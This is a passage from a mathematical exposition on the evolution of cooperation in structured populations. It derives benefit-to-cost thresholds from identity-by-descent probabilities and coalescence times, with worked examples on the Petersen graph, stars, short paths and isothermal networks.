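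Averaging the recursion over all pairs of nodes instead gives (1 − u)q(1) = 1 − Nu × (the average of q over all pairs, including each node with itself). When mutations are rare that average is close to 1, and the two equations combine into

q(n) − q(n+1) = u[N p(n) − 1],

apart from terms in u². The shape of the network enters only through the chance that a walk returns to its start. The first three differences are

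- q(0) − q(1) = u(N − 1),
- q(1) − q(2) = −u,
- q(2) − q(3) = u(N/k − 1).

The minus sign in the second line means that an individual is slightly less likely to be IBD to a neighbour than to whoever is at the end of a two-step walk, because one in k of these walks leads back to the individual itself.

### Why neutral drift is enough

These probabilities describe a population in which the game has no effect, and the question is about selection. Two arguments connect them.

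When mutations are very rare, the population consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors almost all the time. It leaves one of these states only when a mutant takes over, which happens with probability ρC if the mutant is a cooperator and ρD if it is a defector. The population therefore spends time in the two states in the ratio ρC : ρD. *From inclusive fitness to fixation probability in homogeneous structured populations* (Taylor, Day and Wild, 2007) uses this to show that ρC exceeds ρD exactly when cooperators make up more than half of the population on average. Mutation is only a technical device here. As the mutation rate u shrinks, all IBD probabilities tend to 1, but the differences between them stay proportional to u, which cancels from the final condition.

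Cooperators make up more than half the population on average if they give birth more often than they are replaced. This surplus of births is proportional to δ. Selection also changes who tends to live next to whom, but that change is proportional to δ too, so it alters the surplus only by a term in δ². Such terms are negligible under weak selection, so the surplus can be calculated from the arrangements that neutral drift produces. Allen and Nowak prove that, for small δ, ρC > ρD if and only if a cooperator's chance of reproducing minus its chance of being replaced, averaged over the neutral process in the limit of rare mutation, increases with δ.

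All that is still missing is a typical cooperator's surroundings. Anyone IBD to it cooperates for certain, and anyone else cooperates with probability ½. An individual whose probability of being IBD to the cooperator is q therefore cooperates with probability (1 + q)/2. Let f(n) be the expected payoff of the individual at the end of an n-step walk from the cooperator. This individual pays c if it cooperates itself, and receives b in proportion to the cooperators among its neighbours, who are one step further along the walk:

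f(n) = ½[b − c − c q(n) + b q(n+1)].

### The exact thresholds

Under death-birth updating every individual dies with probability 1/N, whatever its payoff, so only births can give cooperators an advantage. A cooperator reproduces when a neighbour dies and the cooperator wins the vacancy against that neighbour's other neighbours. To first order in δ, its chance improves if its payoff is above the average at the end of a two-step walk. The condition is f(0) > f(2), or

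−c[q(0) − q(2)] + b[q(1) − q(3)] > 0.

Adding up the differences listed above gives q(0) − q(2) = u(N − 2) and q(1) − q(3) = u(N/k − 2). The mutation rate cancels, and selection favours cooperation if

**b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)**.

For large N this condition becomes b/c > k, the result of pair approximation. For k = 2 the threshold for b/c is 2(N − 2)/(N − 4), which is exact for the ring. If N is 2k or less, no benefit is large enough to satisfy the condition, because each individual has at least half of the population as neighbours and clustering is too weak to favour cooperation.

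Under birth-death updating a cooperator reproduces more often if its own payoff is high, and neighbours replace it more often if their payoffs are high. The condition is now f(0) > f(1), or

−c(N − 1) − b > 0,

which no positive b and c can satisfy. The same holds for pairwise comparison. The exact calculation for the ring gave the same expression. The benefit counts against cooperation because q(1) is smaller than q(2), so that a cooperator's neighbours receive slightly more help on average than the cooperator does. Allen and Nowak found only one way out, which is to let individuals play against themselves. Then a cooperator keeps part of its own benefit, and in a large population that part must exceed c, so that cooperating simply pays for itself.

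Imitation combines the two comparisons. The weights are the same as in pair approximation, 2 for the contest between neighbours and k for the contest two steps apart:

f(0) > [2f(1) + k f(2)]/(k + 2).

This leads to

b/c > [N(k + 2) − 2k − 2]/(N − 2k − 2),

which approaches k + 2 for large N and equals 4 + 18/(N − 6) on the ring. Network size matters more here than under death-birth updating. For symmetric networks with three neighbours per node, the thresholds are:

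| N | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 21 |
| 20 | 3.86 | 7.67 |
| 100 | 3.13 | 5.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 5.03 |
| Pair approximation | 3 | 5 |

Links can also differ in strength. If each individual has two-thirds of its interactions with one neighbour and one-third with another, a two-step walk returns to its start with probability p(2) = 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The death-birth formula still holds on such symmetric networks, with 1/p(2) in place of k. Here 1/p(2) is 9/5, so in a large population cooperation can succeed with a benefit-to-cost ratio below 2.

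### A network of ten

The Petersen graph is a symmetric network of ten nodes with three neighbours each. It has an outer ring of five nodes and an inner five-pointed star, with each node of the ring linked to a different point of the star. It has no triangles or squares. From any node, the other nine are of only two kinds: three are neighbours and six are two steps away.

The recursion has just two unknowns, x for neighbours and y for nodes at distance two. Of a neighbour's own three neighbours, one is the starting node and two are at distance two from it. A node at distance two has one neighbour that is next to the starting node and two that are, like itself, two steps away. So

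x = (1 − u)(1/3 + 2y/3) and y = (1 − u)(x/3 + 2y/3).

For rare mutations the solution is x = 1 − 9u and y = 1 − 12u. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/3 and otherwise ends at distance two. A three-step walk ends at a neighbour with probability 5/9 and at distance two with probability 4/9. The averages are

| Steps n | p(n) | q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 9u |
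| 2 | 1/3 | 1 − 8u |
| 3 | 0 | 1 − 10.33u |

A cooperator is compared with the individuals at the ends of two-step walks from it. Its disadvantage in costs is proportional to q(0) − q(2) = 8u, and its advantage in benefits to q(1) − q(3) = 1.33u. Cooperation therefore needs b/c > 8/1.33 = 6, as the general formula also gives: (10 − 2)/(10/3 − 2) = 6. Pair approximation would put the threshold at 3, so at b/c = 4 it would predict that selection favours cooperation when selection opposes it.

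### The same threshold from inclusive fitness

Allen and Nowak's proof came seven years after the formula. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, had already derived the condition b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which is the same expression multiplied out. They used inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. The method considers the effects of one cooperative act rather than how a cooperator fares. It adds up the act's effects on everybody's reproduction, weighting each by the affected individual's relatedness to the actor, and selection favours the act if the sum is positive. Because N is fixed, each gain in reproduction comes with an equal loss elsewhere, and most of the calculation goes into finding out who loses.

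IBD probabilities can serve as the weights. Normally relatedness measures how much more similar two individuals are than two random members of the population, but subtracting a constant from all weights changes nothing when gains and losses add up to zero. Taylor and colleagues required that any two nodes can trade places without changing the network, which is slightly stricter than symmetry. The recursion then simplifies to two facts, which hold for rare mutations. Let i be the actor:

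- Seen from i, the neighbours of any other node j have an average IBD probability of q_ij + u, so they are a little more closely related to i than j is.
- The neighbours of i itself have an average of 1 − u(N − 1).

Suppose that i gives a benefit b to its neighbour j. Under birth-death updating j reproduces more often, and its offspring displace j's neighbours. The gain has weight q_ij and the loss has weight q_ij + u, so the gift is worth −bu. The cost makes i reproduce less often, which spares i's neighbours. The loss has weight 1 and the gain 1 − u(N − 1), which comes to −cu(N − 1). Leaving out the common factor u, the inclusive fitness effect is

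−b − c(N − 1).

Under death-birth updating, j becomes more likely to win vacancies next to it, and the losers are the individuals on the other sides of those vacancies, two steps from j. The first step away from j raises the average weight by u. The second step raises it by u again, except when the first step led to i, which has probability 1/k. From there the average falls by u(N − 1). The losers' average weight is therefore q_ij + 2u − uN/k, and the gift is worth bu(N/k − 2). For the cost, the two steps start at i and lead to an average of 1 − u(N − 2), so the cost comes to −cu(N − 2). The total, again without u, is

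b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2).

This is positive exactly when b/c is above the threshold. The formulas also cover populations in which an individual's game partners may differ from the individuals its offspring can replace. In the death-birth formula, 1/k then becomes the probability that an actor's next offspring replaces a randomly chosen one of its partners. The birth-death formula doesn't change. It is the same as in a population where everyone is equally likely to meet and replace everyone else, so no choice of partners can help cooperation.

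Taylor and colleagues tested the death-birth formula by simulation on networks of 6 to 20 nodes with three neighbours per node. They set c to 0.1, varied b/c from 1 to 10, and did 10,000 runs for each combination of N and b/c. Each run started with one cooperator on a random node and continued until one strategy had taken over. They then checked whether the share of runs in which cooperators took over was above 1/N, below 1/N or statistically indistinguishable from it. The formula predicted the outcomes well across all these sizes, including the steep rise of the threshold as N approaches 6, where it becomes infinite.

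The simulations are a demanding test because selection was not very weak. With b/c = 10, a defector surrounded by cooperators had twice the baseline fecundity. But the simulations have limited precision. For N = 10, the sampling error of a fixation probability near 0.1 is about 0.003 after 10,000 runs, so only differences of at least about 6% from the neutral value show up reliably. Most points close to the predicted curve are therefore undecided, and the runs could not locate the threshold precisely, so its exact value has to come from the proof.

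### Frequent mutation raises the threshold

The results so far assume that mutations are vanishingly rare. That may be reasonable for genes, but people who copy each other's behaviour also try out new strategies at random, sometimes often. Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012), in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs*, worked out the effect of mutation at any rate. Because new mutants keep appearing, no strategy takes over for good, so cooperation counts as successful if cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run.

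Their networks have one more symmetry, namely that all neighbours of a node are equivalent. A single number then describes the clustering: q, the probability that two neighbours are IBD. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k(1 − u)(1 − u − q)/[1 − u − q − (k − 1)q u(2 − u)].

Once the network and the mutation rate are fixed, only q remains to be solved for. *Approximating Laplace transforms of meeting times for some symmetric Markov chains* (2014) also starts from this point. When mutations are rare, q is 1 − (N − 1)u, and the formula again gives k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

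On an infinite tree with k neighbours per node, the condition reduces to b/c > k/[(k − 1)q]. In pair approximation, a cooperator competing for an empty node has exactly one more cooperating neighbour than its defecting rival. On the tree with mutation, the difference is (k − 1)q, which approaches 1 as u approaches zero and shrinks as u grows, because mutants appear inside clusters and break them up. For k = 3 and u = 0.1, q is 0.39, so the difference is 0.78 and the threshold for b/c rises from 3 to 3.82.

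The effect depends on the network, not only on its degree:

| Network | u near 0 | u = 0.01 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite tree, k = 3 | 3 | 3.09 | 3.82 |
| Infinite tree, k = 4 | 4 | 4.08 | 4.82 |
| Infinite square lattice, k = 4 | 4 | 4.26 | 5.59 |
| Petersen graph, k = 3 | 6 | 6.05 | 6.5 |

The tree and the lattice with four neighbours have the same threshold when mutations are rare, but a mutation rate of 1% raises it about three times as much on the lattice as on the tree. On a lattice, the lines of descent of two neighbours are certain to meet eventually, but often only after a very long time, which leaves many opportunities for mutation. On a tree, many pairs of lines never meet, and those that do usually meet quickly.

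Allen and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on a lattice of 20 by 20 nodes and on random regular networks of 400 nodes with three neighbours each. They used δ = 0.01 and between 400 and 40,000 runs per point. The thresholds for the infinite lattice and tree correctly predicted which strategy did better on these finite networks. The simulations measured which strategy reproduced more often, which is less noisy than the average number of cooperators. Under birth-death updating, cooperation fails at every mutation rate.

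### Is it kin selection?

Ohtsuki and colleagues had likened 1/k to the relatedness r in Hamilton's rule, b/c > 1/r. Two papers published in 2007, the same year as Taylor and colleagues' formula, went further and claimed that the result was an example of kin selection.

Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter (2007), in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*, argue that networks are not a new route to cooperation. Offspring settle next to their parents, so an individual that helps a neighbour is likely to be helping a relative. Lehmann et al. recovered the thresholds for both death-birth and imitation updating from an older model of populations with limited dispersal. In that model, selection can favour helping individuals at a given distance only if the chance that one's offspring disperses there exceeds 2/N. For neighbours the chance is 1/k, which again gives N > 2k. Where the chance is below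 2/N, selection can even favour harming individuals at a cost to oneself.

Their analysis also brought out a condition that the network models had built in without comment. Only one individual dies at a time, so parents live next to their offspring for a while. Lehmann and colleagues considered an infinite ring on which each individual survives a time step with probability s, and found the condition

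b/c > 1 + 1/√s.

The threshold approaches the familiar value of 2 as s approaches 1, but it is 3 at s = 1/4 and 11 at s = 1/100. If everybody dies at once, the threshold is infinite, because competition among relatives exactly cancels the help they give each other. So the b/c > k rule needs overlapping generations as well as local dispersal.

Grafen (2007), in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, agreed that the result belongs to Hamilton's theory but rejected the analogy between 1/k and relatedness. His argument is easiest to follow on the ring of six, where the exact threshold is 4. On a ring of N, the relatedness between individuals d steps apart is 1 − 6d(N − d)/(N² − 1). Under death-birth updating, one cooperator changes the expected reproduction of each individual as follows (leaving out the factor δ/N, and with payoffs summed over both neighbours):

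| Distance from the cooperator | Individuals | Relatedness | Effect on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −c |
| 1 | 2 | 1/7 | +b/4 |
| 2 | 2 | −13/35 | +c/2 |
| 3 | 1 | −19/35 | −b/2 |

The effects add up to zero, as they must in a population of fixed size. Weighted by relatedness, they add up to (12/35)b − (48/35)c, which is positive if b/c > 4. Relatedness to a neighbour is 1/7, so b/c > 1/r would give a threshold of 7, and taking 1/k as relatedness would give 2. Both thresholds are wrong because b and c are payoffs, whereas Hamilton's rule uses effects on reproduction, which also reach individuals who never play with the cooperator.

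On a long ring, relatedness falls linearly with distance near the cooperator, which let Grafen explain the threshold of 2 for b/c directly. Help makes a neighbour more likely to win a vacancy on either side of it. One of these vacancies is the cooperator's own node, where the neighbour wins at the expense of the cooperator's other neighbour, which is just as closely related to the cooperator. That half of the help therefore has no net effect. The other half is worth as much to the cooperator as an equal increase in its own chance of winning a vacancy, so b counts half as much as c.

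Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, generalised this bookkeeping to all symmetric networks. The result depends on how far away the losses fall. If they fall on the recipient's immediate neighbours, as under birth-death updating, they exactly cancel the effect of clustering. If they fall two steps away, as under death-birth updating, closeness to relatives outweighs competition with them. Grafen and Archetti also showed that the order of birth and death does not matter. If payoff affects who dies instead of who reproduces, the two rules swap results, so birth-death can favour cooperation and death-birth cannot. If payoff affects both stages, cooperation needs roughly twice the benefit-to-cost ratio. Allen and Nowak's conditions agree on the first point.

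Cooperation fails under birth-death updating even if individuals play with one set of neighbours and compete with another. Allen and Nowak therefore think it is incomplete to explain the failure by saying that individuals compete with the same neighbours they help. Taylor and colleagues' birth-death formula supports them because it does not depend on the choice of partners. The failure is better explained by which individuals bear the losses.

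The main limit of the kin-selection reading is that it relies on additive payoffs, meaning that the effect of two cooperators on each other is the sum of what each does separately. In a general game this requires R + P = S + T. The donation game meets the condition, since (b − c) + 0 = −c + b, but most games do not. Taylor and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of weak selection. In their own work, a mutation changes behaviour only slightly, so any extra effect of two mutants meeting is proportional to δ² and negligible. In the network literature, a mutant's strategy can be completely different, but the whole game has little effect on reproduction. The extra effect is then of the same order as the game's other effects and cannot be ignored. Grafen also concedes that weak selection does not always make payoffs additive, citing Ohtsuki and Nowak's games on the ring.

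Even for non-additive games, as Nowak and colleagues note, solving the donation game is enough to find out which of two strategies is more common in the long run, because its critical ratio fixes the structure coefficient σ that determines the more common strategy in every other two-strategy game. The comparison of ρC with ρD therefore carries over to non-additive games, but the comparison with 1/N does not. In a non-additive game, both strategies can have fixation probabilities above 1/N, or both below it, and inclusive fitness in Taylor and colleagues' sense does not distinguish these cases.

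For the donation game, Allen and Nowak's proof uses the same IBD probabilities that Taylor and colleagues use as weights, and both calculations give the threshold k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), even for the smallest network. People mostly disagree about whether "kin selection" explains this threshold or only redescribes it. The redescription has been useful, since it led to the condition on overlapping generations and showed why reversing the order of birth and death is not what matters. But it has not produced a simpler rule. Lehmann and colleagues write that their own inequality is no more general than the many others that follow from different life cycles.

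## Coalescence times: the exact condition on any network

The identity-by-descent argument fails without symmetry. It weights births and deaths equally at every node, and it assumes that the return probabilities p(n) are the same from every node. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen and colleagues drop both assumptions and derive a condition for cooperation that is exact at weak selection on any connected network, including networks with unequal degrees and links of unequal strength.

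### From shared ancestry to meeting times

The recursion for q_ij follows two lines of descent backwards, one birth at a time. Each birth moves one line or the other, with equal probability, to a random neighbouring node. Under death-birth updating, the probabilities are equal even if nodes differ in degree, because every node's occupant is replaced equally often. The lines therefore behave like two random walks, only one of which moves at each step. The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of steps until walks starting at i and j meet.

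Each step corresponds to one birth, and so to one chance u of a mutation. If the walkers meet after T steps, the two individuals are IBD with probability (1 − u)^T, which is about 1 − uT when mutations are rare. Averaging over T gives

q_ij ≈ 1 − uτ_ij.

On the Petersen graph the IBD probabilities were 1 − 9u for neighbours and 1 − 12u for nodes two steps apart, so the coalescence times are 9 and 12. Inserting the approximation into the recursion for q_ij removes the mutation rate altogether:

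τ_ij = 1 + ½ × [average of τ_hj over the neighbours h of i + average of τ_ih over the neighbours h of j],

with τ_ii = 0. These equations have exactly one solution if the network is connected.

Coalescence times also have a meaning forwards in time. If one cooperator starts on a random node and neutral drift runs until one strategy has taken over, τ_ij is the expected number of time steps in which i and j have different strategies. They differ only if their ancestral lines, traced back to the start, have not met and one of the two ancestors is the original cooperator. If the lines have not met, the probability that one of the ancestors is the cooperator is 2/N. One of the lines moves in only a fraction 2/N of all time steps, so the lines take Nτ_ij/2 time steps to meet on average. Multiplying this by 2/N gives τ_ij.

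### Reproductive value

Under death-birth updating, every node is equally likely to lose its occupant, but chances to reproduce depend on position. In a star, for example, one hub is linked to ten leaves that have no other links. The hub's occupant reproduces whenever a leaf's occupant dies. A leaf's occupant can reproduce only when the hub's occupant dies, and then it competes with nine others. A cooperator on the hub will therefore usually have more offspring than a defector on a leaf even if δ = 0, so a surplus of births no longer shows that selection favours cooperators.

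The remedy is to give each node a weight. The reproductive value π_i of a node is the probability, under neutral drift, that its present occupant becomes the ancestor of the whole population. A line of descent traced backwards is a random walk, and in the long run a random walk visits each node in proportion to its degree. Hence

π_i = k_i/K,

where K is the sum of all degrees. This is the result of Maciejewski that the three-node line illustrated earlier. If links differ in strength, the total strength of a node's links takes the place of its degree.

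The reproductive values of all nodes that hold cooperators add up to a weighted share of cooperators, which stays constant on average under neutral drift. When a node j dies, each of its k_j neighbours has a 1/k_j chance of filling a node with reproductive value k_j/K, so each neighbour's expected gain is 1/K. Summed over its k_i neighbours, node i's expected gain is k_i/K, which equals the value it loses when its own occupant dies. Any systematic change in the weighted share must therefore come from selection.

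### The condition

The weighted share of cooperators ends at 1 or 0, so its expected final value is the fixation probability. If the first cooperator's node is chosen at random, the expected starting value is 1/N. The fixation probability minus 1/N is therefore the sum of the expected changes that selection causes. To first order in δ, we can calculate these changes from the arrangements that neutral drift produces.

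As on symmetric networks, a cooperator's rivals sit at the ends of two-step walks. Since every link offers the same expected gain, selection changes the weighted share in one time step by

Under death-birth updating with weak selection, the expected change per update in the frequency of cooperators, with each node i weighted by its share π_i of the network's total degree, is, to first order in the selection strength δ, (δ/N) × the sum, over all cooperators i, of π_i × (payoff of i − average payoff at the end of a two-step random walk from i).

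The payoffs depend on how long a cooperator and the individual n steps away both cooperate, for n from 0 to 3. If the first cooperator appears at a random node, then under neutral drift each node is a cooperator with probability 1/N at any time. So nodes i and j both cooperate with probability 1/N minus half the probability that their strategies differ. Over the whole process, each additional step of coalescence time reduces the expected time they both cooperate by half a time step.

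Let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step walk whose first node we choose in proportion to reproductive value. Adding everything up gives

ρC ≈ 1/N + (δ/2N) × [−c t_2 + b(t_3 − t_1)].

Each term has a plain meaning:

- **c t_2** is the cooperator's disadvantage in costs. It always pays c, while a rival two steps away pays only when it cooperates too. The longer the two differ, the more the rival saves.
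- **b t_1** is the help that the cooperator misses because its neighbours defect.
- **b t_3** is the help that the rival misses. The rival's neighbours are three steps from the cooperator.

The benefit helps cooperation only if a cooperator's neighbours resemble it more than its rivals' neighbours do, which means t_3 > t_1. In that case selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds

**(b/c)\* = t_2/(t_3 − t_1)**.

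If t_3 is smaller than t_1, the threshold is negative and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Selection can then favour spite, which means paying a cost to harm others. In a population of N in which everyone neighbours everyone else, the threshold is −(N − 1), so selection favours spite if the harm is more than N − 1 times the cost. Allen and colleagues also prove that t_3 − t_1 is always smaller than t_2 in networks of three or more nodes, so any positive threshold is above 1.

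The averages t_n have a short form. Let r_i be the remeeting time of node i, the expected number of steps until two walkers who both start on i meet again, and let p_i be the probability that a two-step walk from i returns to i. Then r_i is 1 plus the average coalescence time between i and its neighbours, and the threshold becomes

(b/c)\* = (Σ π_i r_i − 2)/(Σ π_i r_i p_i − 2).

The remeeting times also satisfy Σ π_i² r_i = 1. In a regular network every π_i is 1/N and every p_i is 1/k, so the remeeting times average N and the two sums are N and N/k. The threshold is then (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), as in the previous section, but this derivation assumes equal degrees but not symmetry.

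### A path of four nodes

The smallest network with unequal degrees and a positive threshold is a path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4. The degrees are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the reproductive values are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. Because the path looks the same from both ends, τ_34 equals τ_12 and τ_24 equals τ_13, which leaves four equations:

- τ_12 = 1 + τ_13/4,
- τ_23 = 1 + τ_13/2,
- τ_13 = 1 + τ_12/4 + τ_23/2 + τ_14/4,
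- τ_14 = 1 + τ_13.

In the first equation, for example, walker 1 can only step onto node 2, where it meets walker 2. Walker 2 steps onto node 1 or node 3 with equal probability. The table lists the solution and the probability that a walk of one, two or three steps joins each kind of pair.

| Pair | Coalescence time | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A node and itself | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
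| An end and its neighbour | 15/7 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The two middle nodes | 23/7 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Nodes two steps apart | 32/7 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The two ends | 39/7 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| **Average t_n** | | **53/21** | **32/21** | **61/21** |

The threshold is (32/21)/(61/21 − 53/21) = 32/8 = 4, and the fixation probability is

ρC ≈ 1/4 + δ(b − 4c)/21.

The mean degree is only 1.5, so replacing k with it, as Ohtsuki and Nowak proposed for many large networks, would give a badly wrong threshold here. The threshold is high because t_3 is only slightly larger than t_1. Most three-step walks on such a short path end at a neighbour of the starting node, so a cooperator and its rival get much of their help from the same individuals. Linking the two ends turns the path into a ring of four, on which no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. The path is the only connected network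 of four nodes with a positive threshold.

### Why a star never favours cooperation

Now take a star with n leaves. A walk alternates between the hub and the leaves, so a three-step walk joins the hub to a random leaf, just as a one-step walk does. Therefore t_1 and t_3 are equal. Solving the equations gives (3n − 1)/(n + 1) for both and t_2 = 2(n − 1)/(n + 1), so that

ρC ≈ 1/N − δc(n − 1)/(n + 1)².

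The benefit disappears because competition on a star occurs only among the leaves, when the hub dies. The hub was every leaf's only neighbour, so all the leaves received the same help, and the cooperators among them are worse off by c. When a leaf dies, the hub's occupant is the only candidate to replace it. The same reasoning applies to any network with two groups of nodes in which each node is linked to every node of the other group and to none of its own. The ring of four is such a network, so its threshold is infinite.

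The small size of the cost term on a star has a separate explanation. A cooperator that helps nobody is simply a mutant with a constant disadvantage. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2019), in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating*, studied mutants with a constant fitness of 1 + δ and found a fixation probability of

1/N + δ(N_eff − 2)/(2N), where N_eff = Σ π_i r_i.

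N_eff is an effective population size, and t_2 is N_eff − 2. If all individuals are neighbours, N_eff equals N. On a star with n leaves, it is 4n/(n + 1), which is always below 4. Weak selection on a star with a thousand leaves changes a mutant's fixation probability, relative to 1/N, by about as much as in a mixed population of four. N_eff can also exceed N. It approaches 1.5 times N when a hub has very weak links to a large number of strongly linked pairs.

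### Any starting arrangement

The condition so far assumes a single cooperator on a random node, but cooperators can also arrive in groups or appear in some places more often than in others. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, derived an expansion of the fixation probability for any starting arrangement and a broad class of update rules. The neutral term is the total reproductive value of the initial cooperators. The term proportional to δ combines the first-order effect of payoffs on each individual's chance of replacing each other individual with the time that groups of individuals spend in the same state under neutral drift. Pairs are enough for the donation game, but games with non-additive payoffs also need triplets, which a later section covers.

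For death-birth updating and averaged payoffs, the expansion is

ρC ≈ (initial reproductive value of cooperators) + (δ/N) × [−c η_2 + b(η_3 − η_1)].

Like t_n, the quantities η_n are averages over n-step walks, but the linear equations that determine them depend on the starting arrangement. For one randomly placed cooperator, η_n = t_n/2, which gives the earlier formula.

A single cooperator that appears on node i with probability μ_i is nearly as easy to handle. In the equation for τ_ij, the constant 1 becomes N(μ_i + μ_j)/2, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Chances must now be compared with a different neutral value, Σ π_i μ_i. On the path of four the results are

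- starting at an end: ρC ≈ 1/6 + δ(b − 4c)/24,
- starting in the middle: ρC ≈ 1/3 + 3δ(b − 4c)/56.

We can check the first result without coalescence times. The descendants of a cooperator at the end of a path always form one unbroken block, so the formula for one-dimensional processes applies, as it did on the cycle. The ratios g(i) of the probability of losing a node to that of gaining one are 2(1 + δc/2), 1 − δ(b/2 − c) and ½(1 + δc/2) for one, two and three cooperators. Substituting them into the formula gives exactly 1/6 + δ(b − 4c)/24.

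On this path the threshold happens to be 4 from either starting place, but on a path of five nodes it is 3 for a cooperator that starts at an end and about 3.15 for one that starts at a random node.

On regular networks, every node has the same reproductive value, and the threshold for a single cooperator is the same wherever it starts. It also stays the same for any number of cooperators if their nodes are random. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, showed that deliberate placement does make a difference. With m cooperators, the neutral fixation probability is m/N, and selection raises it if b/c exceeds

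[m(N − m − 1) + S_1]/[m((N − m)/k − 2) + S_1 + S_2],

provided that the denominator is positive. To obtain S_1, take for each cooperator the probability that a one-step walk from it ends at a cooperator, and add these probabilities up. S_2 is the same sum for two-step walks. For the ring of six, the formula gives:

| Initial cooperators on the ring of six | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| One | 4 |
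| Two next to each other | 3.5 |
| Two with one defector between them | 4 |
| Two on opposite sides | 6 |
| Three in a row | 3.2 |
| Three, alternating with defectors | 4 |

The effect of a second cooperator therefore depends on its position. It lowers the threshold if it is next to the first cooperator, and Chen and colleagues prove that this happens on every regular network where a lone cooperator has a finite threshold. On the ring of six, placing it opposite the first raises the threshold by half. Averaging the cost and benefit terms separately over the fifteen possible pairs gives a threshold of 4, as the result for random placement requires.

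Placement matters mainly in small networks, since the threshold tends to k for every arrangement as N grows. Computing the threshold for a given arrangement is easy, but a network has 2^N arrangements, and Chen and colleagues left open whether an efficient method can find the best one. Under birth-death updating, selection lowers the cooperators' chances for every arrangement.

The expansion also gives the size of selection's effect, which the threshold alone does not. McAvoy and Allen compare two networks of 50 nodes, this time with summed payoffs. The networks' thresholds are about 2.23 and 3.03, so cooperation can succeed on the first at a lower benefit. Yet with b = 10 and c = 1, selection raises the fixation probability by about 2.37δ on the first network and 2.69δ on the second. A network with a lower threshold can therefore help cooperators less in a particular game.

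### Effective degree

For one large family of networks, called isothermal, a single number replaces the degree k in the exact threshold. The weight w_ij of a link is the share of individual i's time spent with individual j. A network is isothermal if each individual's shares add up to 1 and w_ij always equals w_ji. Some individuals may divide their time among many contacts, while others spend nearly all of it with one. Every individual in an isothermal network has reproductive value 1/N.

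Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, start from the Simpson degree of a node,

κ_i = 1/Σ_j w_ij².

This is the effective number of neighbours. It equals the actual number if the individual treats all neighbours alike and is smaller otherwise. On symmetric networks it is the 1/p(2) that took the place of k. The effective degree of the whole network is the harmonic mean of the Simpson degrees, weighted by remeeting times:

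κ̃ = N²/Σ_i (r_i/κ_i).

A two-step walk from i returns with probability 1/κ_i, so the earlier expressions reduce to t_1 = N − 1, t_2 = N − 2 and t_3 = N + N/κ̃ − 3. Selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating if

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/κ̃ − 2),

which is the formula for regular networks with κ̃ in place of k. For large N it becomes b/c > κ̃.

A few individuals with very many contacts raise the threshold only slightly, because a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values. For example, if extremely weak links join a ring of N/2 individuals to a group of N/2 individuals who are all linked to one another, the effective degree is the harmonic mean of 2 and N/2 − 1, or 4(N − 2)/(N + 2). With 100 individuals in total, the average Simpson degree is 25.5, the effective degree is 3.84 and the threshold is 4.08. As the population grows, the average Simpson degree increases without limit,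 while the threshold tends to 4.

The weights r_i could undo this if well-connected nodes had very long remeeting times. Allen, Lippner and Nowak limit that effect by showing that, for large N, no remeeting time exceeds about N/g, where g is the spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix of weights. If random walks spread quickly through the network, g is large and no node can dominate the mean.

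Under birth-death updating the rivals are one step away, so the condition is −c t_1 + b(t_2 − t_1) > 0. On every isothermal network this becomes −c(N − 1) − b > 0, which cannot hold for positive b and c. The failure shown for symmetric networks in the previous section therefore extends to all isothermal ones.

Large networks with unequal reproductive values behave similarly, provided that no node's reproductive value is large compared with its return probability p_i. Allen and colleagues show in their earlier paper that the threshold then tends to 1/p̄, where p̄ is the average of the p_i weighted by π_i r_i. The threshold is low if most individuals have a partner who chooses them in return, so strong ties between pairs favour cooperation. A star does not meet this condition on reproductive values, because its hub holds half of the total.

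### The recipe, and networks that change

Wang and colleagues describe the method as three steps:

1. From the update rule and the starting arrangement, work out how individuals replace each other under neutral drift and derive a general condition for success.
2. Insert the payoffs, which determine which coalescence times the condition contains.
3. Solve the equations for the network in question.

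Any change to how replacement works under neutral drift requires restarting the derivation from step 1. Under birth-death updating, for example, a node whose neighbours have few links loses its occupant often, because each of those neighbours chooses among few nodes when it reproduces. Lines of descent therefore leave different nodes at different rates, the reproductive value is proportional to 1/k_i instead of k_i, and the coalescence times must be recalculated.

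A new payoff rule needs only steps 2 and 3. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, keep death-birth updating but let an individual's fitness depend on its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of its neighbours. A positive λ means that individuals do better when their neighbours do well, and a negative λ the opposite. Since payoffs don't matter under neutral drift, the coalescence times are unchanged. The neighbours' payoffs lengthen each walk by one step, so a four-step term appears:

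(b/c)\* = [t_2 + λ(t_3 − t_1)]/[t_3 − t_1 + λ(t_4 − t_2)].

On the path of four nodes, t_4 is 40/21 and the threshold becomes (4 + λ)/(1 + λ) for λ above −1. The threshold is 4 at λ = 0, 3 at λ = ½ and 7 at λ = −½. Moderate positive values of λ also lower the threshold on the larger networks that Xiong and colleagues examined.

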